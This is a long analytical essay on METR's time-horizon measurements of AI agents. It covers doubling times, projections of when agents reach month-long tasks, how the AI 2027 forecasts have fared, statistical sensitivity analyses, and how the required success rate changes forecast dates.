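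Progress may have sped up again since October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. This comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, and includes models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace.

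The horizon data don't show this second speed-up. The latest doubling time of 3.6 months is slightly longer than the 2.9 months METR had found on TH1.1 for models since 2024. But the intervals are too wide to rule out a change, and public models may lag behind the models companies use internally.

### What the newer models did better

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better logical reasoning and tool use. Reliability matters because halving the chance of a fatal mistake at each step roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete at a given success rate. For example, an agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5. If the chance of a fatal mistake falls to 0.5%, the agent can complete 138 steps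 with the same success rate.

Recovering from mistakes has the same effect. An agent that still makes an error in 1% of steps, but notices and repairs half of these errors, also has a 0.5% chance of a fatal mistake at each step. Tools help because an agent that runs its own code can find errors it would otherwise miss.

Greater reliability can't account for all the growth, because GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt. An agent that always fails a task probably lacks a skill or idea the task needs, so better reasoning must explain part of the growth. Kwa and colleagues' finding also covers progress only up to early 2025. That includes the start of the faster period, but not the growth from one hour to a working week.

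## When would the trend reach month-long projects, and have earlier projections held up?

If the 50% horizon is 40 hours in late 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a work-month of 167 hours around the middle of 2027. In early 2025, METR's main projection for reaching that length was mid-2029. Both projections use the same formula, but with different starting points and doubling times.

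### Calculating the date

The target divided by the current horizon is the growth still needed. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is the number of doublings, and each doubling takes *D* months:

*months to target = D × log₂(target / current horizon)*

In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour. Reaching 167 hours, or one month of full-time work, takes about 7.4 doublings (log₂ 167). The trend would get there in June 2029 (52 months) if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in August 2027 (30 months) if it doubles every four.

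By late 2026 the horizon was about a working week. If we count that as 40 hours, reaching a working month of 167 hours requires growth by a factor of 4.2, or just under 2.1 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 7.4 months from METR's November 2026 update, which gives a date around the start of July 2027. The 95% interval for the doubling time, 2.1 to 4.9 months, gives dates from the end of March to late September 2027. That range is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 40-hour figure.

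### The delay if the true horizon is shorter

Many objections to the forecast amount to a claim that METR's figure is too long for the work someone has in mind, perhaps because that work is messier or has to succeed more often. Suppose the true horizon is *k* times shorter than the measured one. The current horizon in the formula then has to be divided by *k*:

*D × log₂(k × target / current) = D × log₂(target / current) + D × log₂(k)*

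The first term on the right is the original wait, so the second is the delay:

*delay = D × log₂(k)*

The delay doesn't depend on the target or on today's horizon.

| True horizon is shorter by a factor of | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 23 months | 12 months |
| 100 | 47 months | 24 months |

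Such an error could come from the human times. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At the latest doubling time, this moves the date by a little over four months. In the same analysis, accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%, which makes the date one to two months earlier.

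The rule works only if the true horizon grows as fast as the measured one. If it grows more slowly, its longer doubling time applies to all the remaining growth. For example, a true horizon of eight hours, a fifth of the measured 40, needs about 4.4 doublings to reach 167 hours. That takes 16 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, but 31 months if each takes seven.

In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to show that the projected date depended much more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. With a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, the horizon would reach one month about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon would delay that by only 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

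Now that only two doublings remain, a doubling time of 7.2 months instead of 3.6 would push the forecast date back by about seven months, and so would a fourfold overestimate of the horizon. Compared with disputes about the pace of growth, disputes about what METR's tasks represent therefore matter much more to the forecast than they did in 2025.

### The published dates

Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a one-month horizon is mid-2029. Their discussion gives an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, although their introduction extends the range to mid-2031. If growth follows the faster trend of 2024 and early 2025, they expect the horizon to reach one month in 2027 or even late 2026. They have little confidence in that estimate because it is based on only seven frontier models.

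Kwa and colleagues estimated the interval by randomly changing their data 10,000 times for each source of noise and recalculating the date each time. They resampled the tasks, runs and models, varied the statistical settings, and multiplied each task's length by a random factor. Almost none of these changes made the doubling time much longer than eight months, which is why the interval is only about two years wide. The calculation leaves out future changes in the trend and the difference between METR's tasks and real work. They thought these two accounted for most of their uncertainty, so the interval is much too narrow as a forecast of when agents will do month-long projects at a company.

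In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues noted that a naive extrapolation puts the time horizon at about 200 hours, the length of their longest tasks, in July 2027. The formula gives nearly the same date, since going from 40 to 200 hours takes 2.3 doublings, or 8.4 months. At this pace, the horizon would reach 167 hours about a month before it reaches 200. METR might have trouble confirming either, because estimates become unreliable near the top of a task suite, as they did above 16 hours on TH1.1.

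The original central date of mid-2029 would be right only if growth slowed sharply, to one doubling every 15 months between 40 hours in November 2026 and 167 hours in mid-2029. Even the early end of the interval, mid-2028, would require the doubling time to rise to about nine months.

### Exponential, hyperbolic or something in between?

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. On a *hyperbolic* curve, the horizon is inversely proportional to the time left until some fixed date, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves and becomes infinite on that date. A milder form of superexponential growth makes each doubling a fixed percentage shorter than the one before. If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes 10% less time, *n* doublings take:

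*months = D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1*

The total never exceeds 10 × *D*, however large *n* becomes, so this curve also reaches infinity at a finite date. The table compares three curves that start at one hour and take four months to double for the first time.

| Horizon | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 8 hours | 12 months | 11 months | 7 months |
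| 40 hours | 21 months | 17 months | 7.8 months |
| 167 hours | 30 months | 22 months | just under 8 months |
| 2,000 hours (a work-year) | 44 months | 27 months | just under 8 months |
| Infinite | never | 40 months | 8 months |

#### Why METR chose the exponential

The exponential fit better than a hyperbola, and with only two parameters it accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon up to early 2025. Kwa and colleagues also considered a *double exponential*, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. On a log scale, this curve can bend upwards or stay almost straight, so it can always fit at least as well as the plain exponential. But they had only 12 frontier models to fit, so they expected the extra parameters to capture noise and make the forecast worse.

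That is a good reason to prefer a simple curve, but it isn't evidence that growth will stay exponential. Kwa and colleagues themselves argue that growth can't stay exponential if anyone builds an artificial general intelligence that matches experts on tasks of every length. Such a system would have an infinite horizon at whatever success rate it achieved, and an exponential never reaches infinity, so the trend would have to become faster than exponential before such a system existed.

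#### What the *AI 2027* forecasters assumed

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its supporting *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when a leading company will have a *superhuman coder*, which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the forecast's methods extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for such a system.

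The forecasters gave weight to both exponential and superexponential growth. One put the chance of superexponential growth at 45%, before counting any speed-up from AI doing AI research. In the simulation, each doubling on the superexponential path took 10% less time than the last. The forecasters had formed their views and mostly finished the scenario before METR published its graph, so they did not get the curve by fitting METR's data.

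The AI Futures Project bases its main argument on human skill, which it says seems "horizon-agnostic" because a good coder can write both short and long programs while a poor one can write neither. If AI systems acquire the same general skills, such as planning and noticing their own mistakes, extra length should eventually stop being an obstacle. Going from one month to two would then require less new ability than going from one hour to two.

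A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose again that an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step. If training halves that chance every five months, the horizon doubles every five months, so growth is exponential. If training instead removes 0.1 percentage points each month, the chance also halves in the first five months, but it halves again in the next two and a half and reaches zero ten months after the start, so the horizon follows a hyperbola. Which pattern holds depends on whether the last few kinds of mistake are as hard to remove as the earlier ones.

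Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that superexponential growth has already begun on software tasks whose results are easy to check. An agent on such a task can keep testing its work and fixing the errors it finds, so a longer task mostly means more rounds of repair. The argument is weaker for other work, where agents have trouble recognising their own poor decisions.

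The weakness of the *AI 2027* simulation is that its forecast depends mostly on the assumed curve and hardly at all on the starting horizon, because all possible doublings together take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of four months, an agent with a one-hour horizon would reach a work-month in 22 months, and one with a 15-millisecond horizon, 240,000 times shorter, would take 37. When a critic tried starting points this far apart, one of the forecasters conceded that the result was probably wrong. He said they would have thought strongly superexponential growth much less likely from a very short horizon, so the simulation's settings made sense only near the actual one.

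The assumption also strongly affects the dates. The forecasters accept that a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is significantly less likely without it. When one reader set every doubling to be equally hard in their December 2025 model, where horizons grow with the computing power used in training, the date for automated coding moved to 2042.

#### How much the choice matters now

Measurements since early 2025 fit both an exponential and a faster-than-exponential curve. An exponential that starts at one hour in February 2025 and doubles every four months reaches 40 hours after 21 months, in November 2026. If the first doubling instead takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the curve reaches 40 hours within days of the same date. The two curves nearly match at both ends of this period, and the horizons measured in between are too uncertain to show which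 fits better.

The choice between the exponential and superexponential curves makes little difference for month-long tasks. The exponential reaches 167 hours in August 2027 and the superexponential in May 2027. The gap is wider for a work-year of 2,000 hours, which the exponential reaches in October 2028 and the superexponential around the start of that year.

Growth could also be uneven in a way that neither curve describes. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length increases from two to 30 minutes. Their data come from TH1.1, so they can't show whether difficulty also levels off, or rises unusually steeply, between a week and a month.

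### How earlier projections have fared

In March 2025, a forecaster could choose between METR's long-run doubling time of seven months and the recent one of about four months. The table projects both trends forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of one hour and compares the projections with later measurements.

| Date | Seven-month line | Four-month line | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.3 hours on TH1, 3.6 on TH1.1 (GPT-5) |
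| November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 4.8 hours on TH1, about 5 on TH1.1 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | about 12 hours on TH1.1 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | 8 hours | 38 hours | about 40 hours on TH2 (GPT-6 Astra) |

The four-month line was much more accurate than the seven-month line. It was a little low for February 2026, though well inside the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6, and almost exactly right for November. The seven-month line was too low by a factor of more than three in February and five in November. Even if the TH2 figure were halved, in case METR overestimated the human times, it would still be two and a half times the seven-month line's value.

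In August 2025, it was much harder to tell which line was better, because GPT-5's original result lay between the two. The doubling time of about 135 days that ryan_greenblatt calculated for that year turned out to be a good guide. From GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on TH1, it implied eight hours by about April 2026 and 25 hours by late November. From GPT-5's longer horizon on TH1.1, it implied 40 hours by November, about what METR measured. He had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025, and it arrived by February 2026.

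#### The *AI 2027* curve

*AI 2027* showed its coding forecast at an 80% success rate, where horizons are several times shorter. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20. A commenter pointed out that the scenario's superexponential curve reached about four hours by the end of 2025. Matching it would have required the horizon to grow nearly tenfold from GPT-5's within five months, which the commenter took as strong evidence against the curve.

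The forecasters later said they had drawn that curve incorrectly. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared METR's results with a central path from the model, one that reaches a superhuman coder at the scenario's pace, and found that the 80% horizon was advancing 1.04 times as fast. The forecasters were grading themselves, and less than a year of data can't confirm a superexponential curve, because such a curve differs little from an exponential over the first few doublings. They had also expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

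By late 2026, the *AI 2027* scenario's curve was again well above the available estimates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared it with the length of tasks AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the scenario's horizon was 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. Horizons inferred from METR's trend and the models' ECI scores were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, so the scenario's horizon was about three times the estimates based on METR's tasks. The larger gap is between those tasks and the companies' own work, which the March 2025 projections did not try to predict.

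The forecasters' expected dates have moved both later and earlier. In the February grading, Eli Lifland's median date for full automation of coding was in the early 2030s. Nine months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided companies did not deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was advancing changed their minds most. None of the simple extrapolations they list uses time horizons, so their new date is not another projection of METR's trend line.

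#### Guesses for the end of 2026

Staff at METR expected fast growth but gave low odds to what happened. In a rough poll in late 2025, when the best measured horizon was a little under three hours, they gave an average probability of 68% that it would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026 and 29% that it would exceed 32. These answers suggest a median slightly above 20 hours. One commenter objected that 20 hours was well above the trend, since it required nearly three doublings in little over a year. Yet Claude Mythos Preview passed 16 hours in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week exceeds 32. Only ten people answered the 32-hour question, and it concerned a measure similar to the one METR used then, so the change to TH2 makes the comparison inexact.

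In January 2026, Cotra similarly forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours and assumed two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, then added a little in case growth had sped up.

In March she wrote that this already looked much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours after only two and a half months. She counted 19 tasks in METR's suite as longer than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once and four in all six attempts. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, if METR could find tasks to measure it.

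Cotra also worked out what she would have predicted by applying different past growth rates strictly:

| Period used | Doubling time | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | about 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

She had allowed 12 months of growth from the start of January, but later realised that she should have counted from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. The projected horizons therefore apply to late November 2026, when METR reported about 40 hours. The projection based on the growth rate since 2024 came closest. Her January median was too low, while her March guess was more than twice the latest measurement, with a month of the year left. She had overcorrected in response to a single impressive model, although she had warned that the estimate of its time horizon was very noisy.

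Cotra concluded that she should have relied on the previous year's growth instead of the previous seven years'. That would have worked better for 2026 than her rule of two doublings a year, but there is little evidence that it works in general. All these forecasts concern the same series of measurements over less than two years, so their results are closer to one test than to five independent ones. Recent growth is also a poor guide just after the pace changes, as it did after GPT-4.

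The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027 has not appeared so far. If it began now and the doubling time returned to seven months, the remaining two doublings would take 14 months, and the 50% horizon would reach a work-month in early 2028.

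## How much do the estimates depend on statistical choices?

Analysing METR's data in a different but equally reasonable way can change the estimate of a leading model's 50% horizon by a third or more. The estimated doubling time over several years changes much less. Estimates of growth since 2025 are less certain because they depend on the longest tasks. METR has few of those and has timed people on even fewer.

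### Too few tasks at the top

Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra. The interval extends further above the estimate (a factor of 5.5) than below it (a factor of 2.3). The model's successes on TH1.1's many one- to two-hour tasks rule out a very short horizon, but only failures on long tasks can rule out a very long one, and the model had few of those failures. It solved most of the tasks above eight hours at least once, and no task in the suite takes more than 30 hours. When a bootstrap sample leaves out the hardest tasks, so few failures remain that the fitted curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task.

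This is a *ceiling effect*, and it gets worse as models improve. Because of it, METR warned in May 2026 against trusting measurements above 16 hours on TH1.1. The longest tasks in TH2 are about five times as long as GPT-6 Astra's horizon, which leaves roughly as much room above that horizon as TH1.1 left above Claude Opus 4.5's.

Critics complained about the shortage of long tasks before it became this severe. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the pseudonymous writer shash42 pointed out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which TH1 had only 14 tasks. Six of them took two to four hours, and shash42 noted that most of those were cybersecurity contests. The topics of the tasks are public, so a company that trained its model on such contests could lengthen its measured horizon, perhaps without meaning to. One commenter replied that the case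 for exponential growth also rests on the previous six years of models and on similar trends in other datasets. This is a good defence of the long-run trend, but it doesn't help much in judging whether growth sped up in 2025.

METR largely accepts the criticism. In METR's note on the measure's limitations, Thomas Kwa explains that the researchers preferred a small number of good tasks because building tasks and timing people were very expensive. He thought the original suite was large enough at first but that its size was becoming a problem by January 2026. He also says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one, because the intervals have usually spanned a factor of about two in each direction.

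### METR's sensitivity analysis

In March 2026, METR published a note by Alexander Barry that re-estimated the horizons under different assumptions. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time, was the most sensitive to these assumptions because it was closest to the limit of what the tasks could measure.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Before METR corrected its fitting mistake | 14 hours 30 minutes |
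| Standard analysis | 12 hours |
| Human times capped at eight hours | about 10 to 11 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for random error in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for random error | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All of these figures lie within the original interval, although the last is at its lower end. Nearly every alternative shortens the horizon. The reductions overlap, so multiplying them together would overstate their combined effect. For example, when every model has the same slope, adjusting for random error shortens the horizon by only another 6%.

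#### The fitting mistake

*Regularization* adds a penalty to a statistical fit to discourage extreme values. METR's code had penalised steep curves, which made every model's curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve reaches 50% near the longest tasks in the suite, and flattening the curve moves that point to even longer tasks. For a weak model, flattening tends to move the point to shorter tasks. The mistake therefore made time horizons appear to grow a little too fast.

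#### The shape of the curve

The logistic formula predicts that a strong agent will almost never fail a very short task, but in practice agents occasionally do. The fitting method gives a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% ten times the penalty of a failure on one with a predicted rate of 50%. These unexpected failures therefore flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

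When Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's data so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. This happened because failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and removing them made it steeper.

Barry tried about ten other curves and fitting methods. Some assumed that every agent has a small chance of failing even trivial tasks, and others did not use the logistic formula. Reasonable methods gave 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the differences were smaller for most other models. Barry compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and it gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over eight hours.

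In a note, Kwa defends METR's formula as easy to understand and quick to compute, and argues that the suite has too few tasks to support a more complicated curve. Those are good reasons not to use one, but a shared slope is simpler than METR's method and predicts better.

Other methods give similar doubling times. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, an independent reanalysis of 18 models, used isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never becomes more likely as tasks get longer. Its measures of capability doubled every 111 to 130 days.

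#### Which tasks count

Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice of curve. About 15% of TH1.1 is public, including all five of its RE-Bench tasks. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, but it shortens Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%.

The RE-Bench tasks explain almost all of this drop. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The RE-Bench tasks reward making code run faster or score higher, which this model does unusually well. Barry concludes that a few tasks can strongly affect one model's result. The small change for most other models is some evidence against cheating through leaked tasks, but it doesn't rule out shash42's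 concern, because a company could also train on the published topics of private tasks.

#### Random errors in human times

People differ widely in how fast they work. Barry estimates that about 80% of individual baseliner attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" human time. When METR's staff or outside experts estimate the time instead, about 80% of their figures fall within a factor of four.

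Errors in the recorded task times bias the horizons of strong agents upward. Some of the tasks with the longest recorded times are really shorter, but the person timed on them was slow or the estimate was too high. Agents find these tasks easier than tasks that really take that long, so a strong agent appears to do better on very long tasks than it does.

Barry estimated the size of this effect by adding more random error to the human times. This lengthened Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on average. Barry extended that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no error, which came out 36% shorter. This figure is very rough, because Barry could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

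The adjustment made little difference to the estimates for models before Claude Opus 4.5, so it also slows the recent trend. Horizons rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, a doubling time of 3.3 months. If Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was really 7 hours 38 minutes, the doubling time was 4.1 months, still much shorter than the original estimate of seven months.

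### Is every doubling an equal step?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the TH1.1 results of 26 models by letting the data determine how difficulty rises:

*log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *α* is the model's ability and *β* is a slope shared by all models. In METR's version, *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian replaced it with a *spline*, a flexible curve made of several pieces that join smoothly, and required only that difficulty never falls as human time increases. Barry had also tried splines, with less success, probably because each model had its own spline. A shared curve can draw on the results of all 26 models.

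They then added a method from item response theory. This version estimates each task's difficulty based on which models solved it, rather than assuming that human completion time determines it. A two-hour task gets a low difficulty if nearly every model solves it and a high one if none do. The spline then describes the average difficulty of tasks of each length, and individual tasks and task families can be easier or harder than that average.

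Researchers found that task difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between two and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. That range covers almost four of the roughly 16 doublings in time horizon between GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra. When a model's horizon grows from four minutes to 15, its chance of success at every task length improves much less than it does for similar proportional increases elsewhere. Equal steps on METR's graph therefore don't always represent equal gains in ability.

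To check that they weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on task families they had left out. Both of their statistical models scored better than a logistic curve with a shared slope on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the curves for the strongest AI models barely changed. The finding therefore matters more for the history of the trend than for the horizons of today's best AI models.

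It also leaves the trend intact. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's ability, *α*, against its release date, after rescaling it to match METR's graph. The rescaled abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates were. METR's graph may therefore track general ability at software tasks better than it tracks the length of task a model can do. A forecaster can extend a steady rise in ability, but still has to convert the result into hours. If difficulty again rises little with task length between a week and a month, models would manage month-long tasks sooner than the trend implies. A steep rise in difficulty would delay them.

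Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. Jonas Moss argued in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's horizons describe only a task of typical difficulty, and that they are roughly ten times too long at an 80% success rate. A commenter replied that METR's curve already reflects the variation, because METR fits it to results on both easy and hard tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's results support the reply. When they modelled the variation explicitly and averaged over it, their curves for the strongest models nearly matched the simpler curves. Even Moss expected the correction to move forecasts by no more than about a year.

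### Errors in the human times

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which allowed for small numbers of attempts, failed attempts and estimated times, changed the horizons much more than the doubling time. The doubling time is more stable because it depends only on ratios between horizons. Suppose every recorded human time is *c* times the true one. Then every horizon is also *c* times too long, and on METR's graph:

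*log₂(measured horizon) = log₂(true horizon) + log₂ c*

The last term is the same for every model, so it moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. For example, Kwa's note acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners. If they were twice as fast on every task, all the horizons would halve and the doubling time would stay the same.

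The way METR averages its baseliners' times has a similar effect. Kwa says that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the average times by about 25%, and considers consistency more important than which average is used.

#### Failed attempts

Leaving out failed attempts is more controversial. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes that person more than six hours. *Survival analysis* can use this partial information. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Kwa agrees that using it would lengthen the recorded times, but still considers many of the failures uninformative.

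ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts, which raises the horizon by 28–47%, would offset much of Barry's reduction for random error. If the two corrections simply multiplied, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would be about 10 or 11 hours, close to METR's original figure.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits one success curve to the human baseliners' successes and failures and another to each AI model's, then finds the longest tasks on which the AI is still more reliable than the people. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The analysis suggests that AI will match people at tasks of any length in roughly 2026 or 2027.

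A measure based on where two curves cross can change very quickly, because the closer the curves are to parallel, the further a small improvement by the AI moves the crossing point. The human curve also includes the failures that METR attributes to causes other than difficulty. If METR is right, the measure understates how well people do on long tasks, and the 1.9-month figure is a poor basis for a forecast.

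#### Errors that grow with task length

An error in measured task lengths changes the doubling time if it is proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones. This could happen if stronger baseliners attempted the harder tasks. Suppose typical baseliners do the one-hour tasks, but people who work twice as fast do the tasks that would take typical baseliners eight hours. METR would record these as four-hour tasks. If models' time horizon grew from the shorter tasks to the longer ones in a year, METR would measure two doublings, or one every six months. Using typical baseliners' times, it would have measured three, or one every four months.

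Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, has pointed out that most of METR's longer tasks have no baseline, so their times are estimates. METR has exaggerated the speed-up in 2025 if those estimates are too long, and understated it if they are too short.

Kwa replies that such errors can't change the long-run doubling time much, because METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, or a little over 13 doublings. A twofold error that builds up gradually across that range changes the rate by only about 8%. The reply is less convincing for recent growth, because the same error matters more over the 5.3 doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra.

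ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners had attempted the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data needed to find out.

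## Which success rate should a forecast use?

The projection that agents will reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2027 assumes a 50% success rate. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, requiring 80% success delays the date by six months to a year. Requiring 99% delays it by roughly two to three years, but nobody has measured a 99% horizon, so that estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the success curve.

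### Why METR reports 50%

The 50% horizon is usually the easiest to estimate. The success curve is steepest there, so an error in the measured success rate changes the horizon least. The curve for the agent in the worked example has a slope of 0.65. If a measurement makes this agent's success rate one percentage point too low, the estimated 50% horizon is 4% too short, the 80% horizon is 6% too short, and the 99% horizon is less than half its true length.

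METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks. These tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. Faulty tasks would matter more too, because the horizon can depend on a single failure in 100 tasks of some length. If two of the 100 are broken, even a perfect agent scores 98% and appears to have no 99% horizon. Kwa and colleagues did not think their data could support even a 95% horizon.

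A model with a 50% success rate may solve fewer than half of its failed tasks on a second attempt. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third, so extra attempts help only with the rest. If it solves those half the time, two attempts at each task raise its overall success rate from 50% to 58%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, two attempts would give 75% and five would give 97%.

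Other agents are similarly consistent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that an agent's repeated runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, this would happen in about 60% of cases.

### The half-life model

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* explains the success curve with a single assumption, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon *h* is the agent's half-life:

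*success probability = 2^(−t/h)*

An agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing one day's work and a 25% chance of completing two days' work, so being able to do a one-day task doesn't mean it can reliably do a two-day task. Ord thinks success rates could fall this way because long tasks consist of many steps, any of which can ruin the result, and because agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

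Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any required success rate *s*:

*t = h × log₂(1/s)*

For 80%, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is 0.32*h*. For 99%, log₂(1/0.99) is about 0.0145, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a 99% horizon of just over ten minutes. The delay rule used earlier for overestimated horizons converts these ratios into months:

| Required success rate | Horizon compared with 50% | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
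|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 times shorter | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 6.6 times shorter | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 69 times shorter | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 693 times shorter | 66 months | 34 months |

The model fitted the early data reasonably well. Ord judged that it matched the results of six agents about as closely as METR's curve did, although it has one adjustable number and METR's has two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, and the difference is small enough to be noise.

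Human success rates did not fit the constant-failure-rate model. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing their earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the result could have a more mundane cause. The human curve combines people of different ability, and the weaker ones fail early, which leaves the stronger ones to succeed at the long tasks.

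### What the measured 80% horizons show

Recent agents have shorter 80% horizons than the half-life model predicts. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online reference page, lists METR's corrected TH1.1 figures for six models. The table compares these figures with the half-life model's predictions.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon (95% interval) | Measured gap |
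|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6.0× |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5.4× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4.3× |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6.3× |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 5.6× |

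All six measurements are below the prediction, but only Claude Opus 4.6's is below it by clearly more than the uncertainty. The six results are not independent, because every model attempted the same tasks.

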